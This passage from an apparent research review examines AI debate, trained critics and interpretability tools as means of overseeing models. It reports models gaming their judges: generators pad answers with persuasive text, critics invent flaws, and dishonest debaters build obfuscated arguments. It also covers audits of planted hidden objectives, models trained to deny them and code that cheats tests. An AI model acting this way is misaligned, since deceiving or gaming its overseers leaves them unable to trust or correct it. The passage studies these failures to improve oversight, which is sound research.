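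In a longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, which is where an overseer is most useful. This result is more hopeful, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, so someone needs to repeat it.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. Half of the freelancers also received research suggestions from the model. The two groups scored 73% and 74%, while accepting the model's answer every time would have scored 75%. People were more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Many had treated their failure to find a contradiction as support for the answer.

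Open consultancy with a frontier model is a difficult baseline for debate. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight protocol had beaten it.

### When the judge is a weaker model

Debate has beaten open consultancy in experiments with AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested the proposer-critic version of debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The critic was a second copy of the proposing model and could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the open consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its solution and no critic replied.

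The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1 because a judge that approves everything can still have high accuracy when most solutions are correct. A judge's F1 score for a class, such as incorrect solutions, is high only if the judge finds most members of that class without putting many others in it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 70% but its macro-F1 is 0.41.

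| Debater and judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate, in points of macro-F1 | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4, not significant | 82% → 31% |
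| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings. In each, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program fails, and the judge would work through it. In the other two pairings, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it.

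The five pairings can't show whether a capable critic or a careful judge would be enough alone, because the two always appeared together. In all five, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the two where debate made no difference, so that advantage alone doesn't explain when debate helps. Whether debate helps depends on whether the critic is better than the particular judge, which a developer can measure before using debate if some tasks have known answers.

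Most of the benefit came from rejecting bad solutions. In the three successful pairings, judges approved incorrect solutions 7 to 10 points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This helps training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches a model to produce more like it. The critic's first message produced nearly all of the effect. Removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged, so a developer who only wants a label could run one critique and skip the rest of the debate.

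The gains of 7 to 16 points are over consultancy, but debate probably also beat the judge alone. With a critic present, the successful judges scored within three points of the critic, which did better than the judge alone. Some of these judges were much weaker than the models they assessed. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles on its own, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%.

But a judge that ends up about as good as its critic depends heavily on that critic. Here the critic could give its own opinion and did not have to defend a false claim. The result shows that some weak judges can use sincere criticism, but not how they would cope with a critic trying to mislead them.

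Carro and colleagues assigned one debater to the false side, and debate had mixed effects on their AI judges' accuracy. When no beliefs were added to the judges' instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, just short of statistical significance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Two Gemini models and GPT-4o showed no significant change. The larger models' training data probably included most of the facts, so the debates gave them little new information.

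Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Opus 4.5 in ability to benefit, and the small open models may be too weak to assess Opus's arguments. Carro and colleagues see a similar pattern in Kenton and colleagues' results. The human judges don't fit this explanation well, since they were presumably further behind the debaters than any of the model judges were, yet they still improved. Carro and colleagues call their explanation tentative because they did not directly vary the gap in ability between judge and debaters.

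### Two different findings about persuasion

People often confuse the claim that persuasive technique helps whichever side uses it with the claim that it helps a false answer more than a true one.

Suppose a judge picks the true answer in 60% of debates between plain speakers. A rhetorical trick raises this to 70% when only the truthful debater uses it and lowers it to 50% when only the opponent does. If both use it, the judge is still right about 60% of the time. But if the trick lowers accuracy by 20 points when the opponent uses it, instead of 10, accuracy falls to about 50% when both use it, and better debaters make the protocol less accurate. Only the second case contradicts the premise that a true claim is easier to defend.

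*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for the first claim. Each of 369 people judged one debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges saw the debate but not the story. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or anchoring (here, building the later argument around facts from the opening).

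Verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the rewritten side, with a 95% range of 2.9 to 14.2. The effect was significant only when the researchers combined the four techniques. They also kept only rewrites that persuaded at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so the figure describes techniques chosen for their effect.

Only 30% of the people who judged a rewritten debate could say which side had the rewritten arguments. These judges agreed with that side less often than the others did, but they were no better at identifying the culprit. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, so the useful link Carro and colleagues found between confidence and accuracy may not hold elsewhere.

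Speaking order had a larger effect than any of this. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. Order is easier to deal with than rhetoric, because a developer can have both sides write at the same time and show each debate in both orders.

The results show that style can change the verdict, so the paper's title is fair if that is what "compromised" means. They do not show that style favours falsehood. About half of the rewrites helped each side, so if style favoured falsehood, people would have been less accurate on the rewritten debates than on the originals. They were right about 51% of the time on both. The published totals imply accuracy of about 60% when the rewriting helped the debater who accused the culprit and 43% when it helped the opponent, so style shifted accuracy by almost the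 same amount in each direction.

With the six AI judges, the techniques also helped the true and false sides about equally. These judges chose correctly in 54% of the original debates, 78% when the true side used a technique, and 28% when the false side did. Selecting successful rewrites exaggerates both shifts, but the selection applied equally to the two sides.

Only 72 people judged the original debates, so these comparisons could easily have missed a ten-point difference in accuracy. Liu and colleagues also never had both debaters use a technique in the same debate, which would have tested the premise more directly.

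The 51% on the original debates is also discouraging because someone who had read nothing would score 50% by guessing, so the debates gave people almost no help in finding the culprit. This may be partly because the researchers chose the innocent suspect whom readers of each story had found most suspicious. Results also varied widely between stories. Among people who explained their verdicts, 72% were right about a missing quarterback and only 29% about a missing briefcase. The false side clearly did well in the briefcase story, but four stories are too few to show that it has a general advantage.

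Carro and colleagues report something closer to the second claim, from panels of AI judges that discussed a debate after reading it. In one set of panels, all three judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one. Judges with the true belief gave up the correct answer in 25.8% of cases when they were in the minority, while minority judges with the false belief switched to the correct answer in 17.7%. In panels of seven, the rates were 16.5% and 8.6%. Carro and colleagues say this could challenge the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

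This result is weak evidence against debate itself, because the judges were persuading one another after the debaters had finished, and pressure from the majority clearly affected them. The gap between the two kinds of minority judge was not significant in a test that accounted for differences in confidence (p = 0.22). The researchers acknowledge that the judges with false beliefs may also have followed their instructions more stubbornly. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the imbalance reversed, to 18.7% and 25.8% with three judges. The result is a good reason not to fill a jury with copies of one model.

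### What would count against debate's premise

By this reference's own criterion, the premise fails if judges facing questions they cannot settle themselves become less accurate as both debaters grow more skilled, and eventually do worse than they would by answering alone.

Both debaters have to improve together, because if one is stronger, the result may show only that the better speaker wins. The judge's accuracy with debate has to be compared with the judge's accuracy alone, not with a consultant's help. The judge may check individual steps, since debate is supposed to break a hard question into smaller claims that the judge can assess, but no single check should decide the answer. If the judge can look up a quotation or run a test case, a false claim may fail however well a debater argues for it.

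The studies that varied the debaters' skill suggest that debate does not fail as debaters get better. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, and Kenton and colleagues found a smaller benefit from stronger debaters. But Khan's judges lacked access to a text, which is easier to make up for than a lack of understanding.

Gemma-3-4B comes closest to meeting the criterion, because its accuracy fell about 25 points from its unaided score, to 47.5%. However, that was with debaters of only one skill level, and 47.5% is about what a judge would score by guessing. If the false side had been systematically more convincing, Gemma should have scored well below 50%, so the small model probably just lost track of the argument. The human judges in the studies by Carro and Rahman improved on their first answers.

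A proper test would put the same questions to the same kinds of judge, including people, after debates at three or more levels of skill. Experts would have to know the answers, and the judges would have to be unable to recall them or look them up. If accuracy were near 60%, the test would need about 1,500 separate judgments at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall between two levels. Carro and colleagues had about 92 people in their main debate condition. AI judges would make such numbers affordable, but a model that can already answer the questions is a poor substitute for an overseer who can't.

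The hardest part would be finding debaters who can argue well for a false answer. Developers fine-tune models to be truthful, and Carro and colleagues had to require a consistent line of argument because the two sides might otherwise have drifted towards the same position. The true answer may win some of these debates only because the opposing model argues weakly for the false one. In that case, the advantage would shrink as models learned to defend false answers as well as true ones, and experiments that only prompt the models would not reveal this decline.

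## Does training models to win debates keep their answers honest?

In the best experiment so far, training a model against a critic kept its answers accurate, while the same training without a critic taught it to fool the judge. The experiment covered only mathematics, and it worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In a similar experiment by another group, the critic learned to persuade the judge to reject correct answers.

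Training is a harder test than prompting because it searches for the judge's errors. A prompted debater may mislead a judge by accident, but a debater in training makes many attempts at many questions, and training reinforces whatever wins. If the judge overrates long replies, attempts that happen to be long will score well and become more common. Developers usually keep the judge fixed, so it doesn't learn to correct this error.

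In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei designed debate as a zero-sum game that models would be trained to win, but most later experiments only prompted the debaters. An early exception, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that judges were more accurate after the debaters had been trained. Those debaters argued for assigned answers about a text the judge could not see, so the gain may again have come from passing on information. Because the answers were assigned, the experiment also could not show whether training makes a model that chooses its own answers more accurate.

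### A critic that trains alongside the model

In August 2026 a Google DeepMind team tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A generator attempts a competition-style maths problem, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both generator and critic under different prompts. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays frozen during training. On its own, the judge solves 66.7% of the held-out problems. The generator starts slightly below that and soon overtakes it.

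The judge votes eight times on each exchange. If six votes accept the solution, the generator receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Their rewards always add up to one, so one gains only when the other loses. For a baseline, the team trained the generator without a critic. To estimate the best achievable result, it trained the generator with rewards for matching the correct answer. In the debate and baseline runs, the team used correct answers only to measure progress.

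| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% | Stays close to the peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

The team measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). A judge scores 1 if its verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they have no relation to it. The formula uses four counts: correct solutions accepted (TP), wrong solutions rejected (TN), wrong solutions accepted (FP) and correct solutions rejected (FN).

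MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. If the generator then learns to persuade the judge, the judge might accept 69 of the correct solutions and 24 of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy would fall only from 87% to 75%, but its MCC would fall from 0.69 to 0.33.

The team treats a falling MCC as a sign of judge hacking. A drop isn't conclusive by itself, because a model that improves honestly also stops making obvious mistakes, and its remaining mistakes are harder to catch. In the baseline, however, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which can't be explained by the generator getting better at mathematics.

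Without a critic, the generator learned to fill its solutions with text meant to sway the judge instead of solve the problem. About 90% of its solutions contained such text by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge kept working through solutions step by step, and its MCC took much longer to fall.

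Keeping accuracy from collapsing is more useful than raising the peak by two points. The team could find each peak because it had the correct answers. A developer working on questions without known answers would have to guess when to stop training, and in the baseline, accuracy collapses if training runs too long.

### Why the 45% figure is not comparable

The team also reports that debate recovered about 45% of a performance gap:

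(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The weak-to-strong studies measure performance gap recovered (PGR) using the weak supervisor's score as the baseline. The baseline in this calculation is a strong model already trained on the weak judge's rewards, so its PGR isn't comparable to theirs. Using the judge's own score of 66.7% as the baseline would give a PGR of 0.76 with debate and 0.56 without a critic. Even those figures would be only loosely comparable to weak-to-strong results, because this judge checks solutions rather than supplying its own answers.

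The 45% is also imprecise, since the published error ranges imply that the true share could be from roughly 15% to 75%. The team warns that these ranges are too narrow because it treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The 77.3% comes from a single training run.

### Keeping the critic under control

In early runs with no length limit, the critic's replies grew longer until it won on almost every problem. The judge was biased towards longer replies, so training rewarded length. The team then penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, which stopped the critic from winning almost every time. However, a critic that has found a subtle error may need more than 150 words to explain it to a weaker judge. At the 150-word limit, the critic was already more aggressive and occasionally dominated, although the generator's accuracy remained stable.

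Asking the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution. The team saw the same nitpicking whether the prompt asked for honesty or for the strongest case against the solution.

When the team told the generator to give wrong answers, the rewards also trained it to ignore that instruction, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The team calls this a relatively mild test, since a harmful goal learned in earlier training may be harder to remove than one in the prompt.

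The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. With no critic, the generator quickly learned to exploit this judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the generator answer the critic slowed it further. With both, the generator was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique. But the arguments were poor. The critic often invented flaws, and the generator replied with more forceful language.

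Another experiment suggests that the judge limited the critic's progress. The critic learned to classify solutions well when it was rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on the judge reaching the correct verdict. The judge may have been too erratic, or too reluctant to change its verdict, for the critic to learn how to convince it. This is worrying for debate, which needs true objections to be persuasive, although the result concerns only one judge.

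### When false criticism pays

The Google DeepMind team contrasts its results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a generator and critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. In the Wells study, the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack correct solutions, and the judge increasingly accepted these attacks.

Accuracy can improve even with such a bad judge. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but the generator is still rewarded twice as often for a correct solution as for a wrong one. That may be good enough for someone who only wants the solutions. It gives no assurance, though, because if the critic learned to make both rates 10%, training would no longer favor correct solutions. A developer without correct answers to check against could not detect this.

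The two experiments differed in how difficult the problems were for the model. Wells and colleagues used an easier set, which their model could already solve and assess almost perfectly. The DeepMind team thinks this is why they restricted the length of the model's reasoning. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic can win only 5% of the time by being honest and must mislead the judge to win more often. In the DeepMind experiment, 75% were correct, so the critic had far more real errors to find. DeepMind's strict word limit probably helped too, since its critic had also dominated before the limit was introduced.

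This explanation implies that as training improves the generator, the critic has fewer real errors to report and more incentive to invent them.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs to train at all. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, looked for a cheaper way to find out. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pair. The researchers then imitated training with best-of-n selection, which means drawing n solutions at random and keeping the one with the highest score. The chance of keeping the solution ranked r-th from the bottom of a pool of 50 is

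(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ

With n = 20, this method keeps the top-scoring solution about 33% of the time, compared with 2% if the choice were random.

The 28 questions came from programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy in some of these settings. Adding a critic usually helped, but selecting the most damaging critiques as well made no detectable difference. A rebuttal from the solver raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs, where the solver gained more from extra thinking than from debate.

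If that held in training, developers could use a fixed critic and avoid most of the difficulty of balancing two learners. But in the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than having no critic. Both findings could be correct, because Arcadia's method selects separately for each question, so it can't show what happens when a model learns a trick on one question and uses it on all the others. A frozen critic can't adapt to such a trick, and the DeepMind team found that these tricks spread easily. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the generator's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical ability did.

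But Arcadia's sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from a better critic, and the DeepMind runs with frozen critics were preliminary. Someone needs to train two copies of the same generator, one against a fixed critic and the other against a critic that keeps learning.

### How much depends on the judge

A model can fool a judge stronger than itself. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on school-level maths with various judges and no critic. A judge with about 15 times as many parameters as the model it supervised accepted 16% of the model's wrong answers at the start of training and 47% late in training. A judge three times the model's size accepted 45% at the start and 99% late in training.

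Wang tested whether hacking depends on the judge's lead over the model or on how well the judge tells correct answers from incorrect ones. Judges that were better at telling them apart tended to end up with less hacking (rank correlation −0.69 across 12 pairings). In two comparisons Wang specified in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled sooner. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations. Nearly all the judges were also at least as strong as the models, so the study provides little evidence about overseeing a much stronger system.

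However, the choice of judge clearly mattered. Three judges from different model families, each with seven or eight billion parameters, ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of the same model's wrong answers. The DeepMind result rests on one judge from the same family as the debaters, and another judge of similar size might have given a very different result. Improving the judge may also help as much as improving the protocol.

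### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can win even if the judge makes no mistakes, by presenting an argument that the honest debater can't refute. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found this problem when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even though both debaters knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

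In one example, two debaters argue about whether a 600-digit number is prime. It is the product of two large primes, and both debaters know from a quick test that it is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factors in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which, and no one knows a fast way to do that. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one divides that half in two and repeats the argument. Any small claim the judge checks will almost certainly be true.

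The honest debater can insist that a long argument contains an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about one that is entirely correct. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it, so the false argument and the true one will usually look the same to the judge.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to be suspicious of arguments that rely on factoring. They saw no such warning sign in the physics arguments. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single error or robust enough to survive a few errors.

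The training experiments barely test the danger of obfuscation, which arises when the complete argument is too long to read, as it would be for a large software project. The judges in these experiments read a whole solution to a maths problem.

### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the error. One debater, the prover, makes an argument, and the other, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

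1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover divides the question into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They divide that subclaim in the same way and continue until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

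The prover earns points by identifying inconsistencies in the estimator's probabilities. If the estimator gave a claim a 90% chance, but its probabilities for the parts imply 60%, a prover who said "too high" gains 0.3 times that round's weight. In the last round, the human's judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities. Later rounds carry more weight, so an honest prover can recover even if the estimator's probabilities have been wrong but consistent until then.

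Suppose a dishonest prover presents ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can consistently give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while being certain that one of them is false. The prover then has to pick a subclaim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, but the same uncertainty that protected its false argument keeps it from doing this well enough to win.

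The guarantee depends on the argument being stable. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where a smaller ρ means a more robust argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to fail before the majority changed, so ρ = 4. In a proof with 20 essential steps, any single error invalidates the proof, so ρ = 20.

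For a debate with d levels of subclaims below the original question, the theorem has two parts:

- An honest prover with a stable argument, who can answer every subclaim in it, can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator.
- Whatever the prover does, some estimator can limit its average payoff to P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is how often the prover answers correctly and η is a small error.

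A prover that is right 60% of the time can't guarantee itself much more than 60% of the reward that an honest prover is guaranteed. When only unstable arguments are available, the protocol rejects them even if the conclusion is true, which makes it safer but less useful.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's computing needs as comparable to the prover's, but their bound on those needs grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff can also be tiny. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, it is 1/4⁶, or about 0.0002, although the payoff from the final round alone can be as high as 1. Training could easily fail to pick up such a small difference. These are worst-case bounds, and a trained estimator may need much less computation.

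The theorem also assumes that the human's final judgment is correct and that training reaches an equilibrium. It limits dishonest provers only on average across questions, so a prover could still be dishonest on a few important ones. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, question the assumption that debaters can learn an honest winning strategy from the judge's verdicts whenever one exists. They construct problems that debaters can't learn as opponents but can learn with a limited number of mistakes if they cooperate. They also show that in some problems, a learner that would make d mistakes with a perfect judge makes a number proportional to d × k if the judge errs k times. In ordinary online learning, where the learner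 sees labels directly, k wrong labels eventually add only about k mistakes. These are constructed worst cases, so they don't predict how often language models would run into trouble, but they show that a proof that the best strategy is honest doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used the prover-estimator protocol to train language models on long reading tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory. That is a reason not to rely on the theorem yet, but a failed training run can't refute it, because the run may not have met the theorem's assumptions.

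### What training result would count against debate?

Under this reference's criterion, the premise of debate training fails if the judge becomes less reliable despite balanced play, the decline is faster with stronger debaters, and it also occurs outside mathematics. The decline must also persist after competent researchers have tried to repair the protocol.

Play is reasonably balanced when the generator's share of the judge's votes stays within ten percentage points of its accuracy. If 75% of solutions are correct, for example, an accurate judge will accept about 75% of them rather than half. But a judge that accepted 75% of solutions at random would also meet this standard, even though its votes would be useless and its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) would be 0. If MCC kept falling under balanced play, being right would no longer help a debater win, even though neither side had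 overpowered the judge. If the critic wins nearly every debate, the rules need fixing before anyone can draw that conclusion.

Researchers would also have to check that the judge wasn't just facing errors that were harder to spot. At several points in training, they could have it assess the same solutions with and without the critique. If the judge began to do worse with the critique than without it, the debate itself would be causing the decline. Untrained critics help only when they assess solutions better than the judge does, so the test should use critics that start with this advantage.

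Current results do not meet the criterion. In the main DeepMind experiment, debate slowed the judge's decline. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the judge got worse, but the critic won too often for play to count as balanced. Neither group trained debaters of several strengths against the same judge. The DeepMind team's weaker judge declined faster, but Wang's results suggest that a poor judge may be easy to fool no matter who is arguing. Outside mathematics, Arcadia's programming and puzzle results are mildly encouraging, although they come from selection on a few questions.

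The missing experiment would train debaters of at least three sizes against one fixed judge, with word limits adjusted for each size. The questions would cover mathematics and at least one subject where experts know the answers but the judge can't work them out, such as errors in scientific papers. Training should continue well past the point where accuracy stops rising, because even the generator without a critic improved at first, and a critic has the most to gain from false objections once few real errors remain.

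## Can overseers rely on a model's internals instead?

On present evidence, overseers cannot rely on a model's internals instead. Tools that read a model's internal computations have exposed hidden behaviours that researchers planted, but well-designed prompting has usually exposed more of them. When researchers tried three such tools on behaviours nobody had planted, none helped.

Relying on a model's internals is still attractive because a judge who sees only what the model writes can be misled as training makes the writing more persuasive. A tool that reads activations doesn't need the model to argue honestly or describe its reasoning accurately. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor, which makes such a tool more valuable.

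### What the tools do

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | How researchers check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations from a piece of text | A score for one property, such as dishonesty | Accuracy on new labelled examples, preferably of an unfamiliar kind |
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | A short list of active features, each with a label in words | Whether the features can rebuild the activation, and whether each label predicts where its feature is active |
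| Steering | A direction, often the difference between activations on two contrasting sets of prompts | The model's response with that direction added or removed | Comparison with the normal response and with other directions of the same size |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question about them | An answer in words | Questions with known answers |
| Natural-language autoencoder | An activation | A description in words | Whether the description is enough to rebuild the activation |

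Probes are the simplest of these tools and the closest to everyday use. Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that it had put probes into public versions of Gemini to catch people trying to misuse it. Developers can collect plenty of labelled examples of misuse, but not of a model lying about something nobody can check. A lie-detecting probe therefore has to be trained on lies people recognise and then detect those they miss.

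A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples, so it could in principle reveal a problem nobody had thought to look for. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that classifiers built on the features these autoencoders learn were worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and it gave the technique lower priority afterwards. The result is weaker evidence about finding unknown problems, because harmful intent is a property people could already name, which gives an advantage to a probe trained to detect it.

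Steering changes the model's computation, so it can show that a direction affects behaviour rather than only correlating with it. Any detector built with these tools may become less reliable once developers train a model against it.

### Behaviours that researchers planted

To test a detector, researchers need a model with a hidden behaviour they already know about. They usually make one, called a model organism, by training that behaviour into it.

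In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to believe that the reward models used in its training had certain biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes. The model learned to satisfy those biases and hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated it without knowing what was wrong, and three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only chat with the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. Sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data both helped, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the success came from interpretability.

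In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which let them run more than 11,000 investigations. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from constant flattery to a hidden preference for Russia's interests. Some copies learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess. The milder version gave the model evasive answers to imitate, and the tougher version also penalised confessions. They made one model for each combination of behaviour, planting method and concealment training, for a total of 56.

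The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any described the planted behaviour. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The three best tools were all black-box. One made the model continue raw text without the usual chat format, which raised success to 58.0%. Another made it write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third made it begin its reply with chosen words (51.6%). In each case, a second model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, these techniques did no better than chat.

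The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. The logit lens converts activations from the middle of the network directly into scores for words. How much the tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | White-box tools on average, compared with chat alone | Text continuation with a helper |
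|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) | 86.6% success |
| Documents | Tougher | −3.5 points | 82.6% success |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Little change, at about 34% | A modest gain |
| Demonstrations | Tougher | −3.8 points | A gain of 2.1 points at most |

These figures imply that the white-box tools made almost no difference on average across all 56 models. Much of this is due to one tool, steering a model towards honesty, which cut the agent's success to 22.3% because steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent wasted effort on them. The other four tools added about three percentage points on average.

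Text continuation's large lead also deserves less weight, because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own flaw will tend to reproduce them when asked to continue a document. A real flaw is unlikely to come with such documents. Neither kind of tool helped much on the models that are hardest to audit. AuditBench is therefore good evidence that the white-box tools of early 2026 weren't better than prompting, but poor evidence that prompting would find a flaw in a frontier model.

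Results for individual models varied more than the averages. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. A sparse autoencoder pointed the agent towards AI policy and raised this to 8. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and two black-box tools raised it to 15. Other models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. No white-box tool helped with that behaviour, but making the model write the user's messages revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

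Part of the weakness came from the agent. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating. A better agent might get more from the same output, though it might also get more from the black-box tools.

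### When a model explains itself falsely

If a model explains itself truthfully, overseers have little need to look inside it. AuditBench doesn't control how much a model reveals when questioned, so it can't show whether better questioning would have produced the same information a tool extracts. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) directly controls how much the model reveals.

They trained 720 copies of a small Google model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions such as whether to buy a car. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. A third also learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant facts, and a third weren't trained to explain their decisions. A language model then received ten of a copy's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and predicted the copy's other decisions.

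| Added to the ten decisions | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

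Each figure has a 90% range of about two points either way. Gradients measure how much the model's answer would change if each fact changed slightly, and relevance patching refines this idea. Circuit tracing maps how internal features influence one another and the answer.

The last column matters most for oversight, because a model with something to hide would be likely to explain itself falsely, and an overseer who can't check the explanation wouldn't know. In that column's condition, using the model's explanations made predictions slightly worse, while the two gradient methods improved them by about three or four points.

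Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let D be the decisions already seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. The greatest possible gain in accuracy from adding W is at most

√(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information W gives about Y that the other evidence doesn't already contain. If a true explanation already determines the answer, I is zero and even a perfect tool adds nothing.

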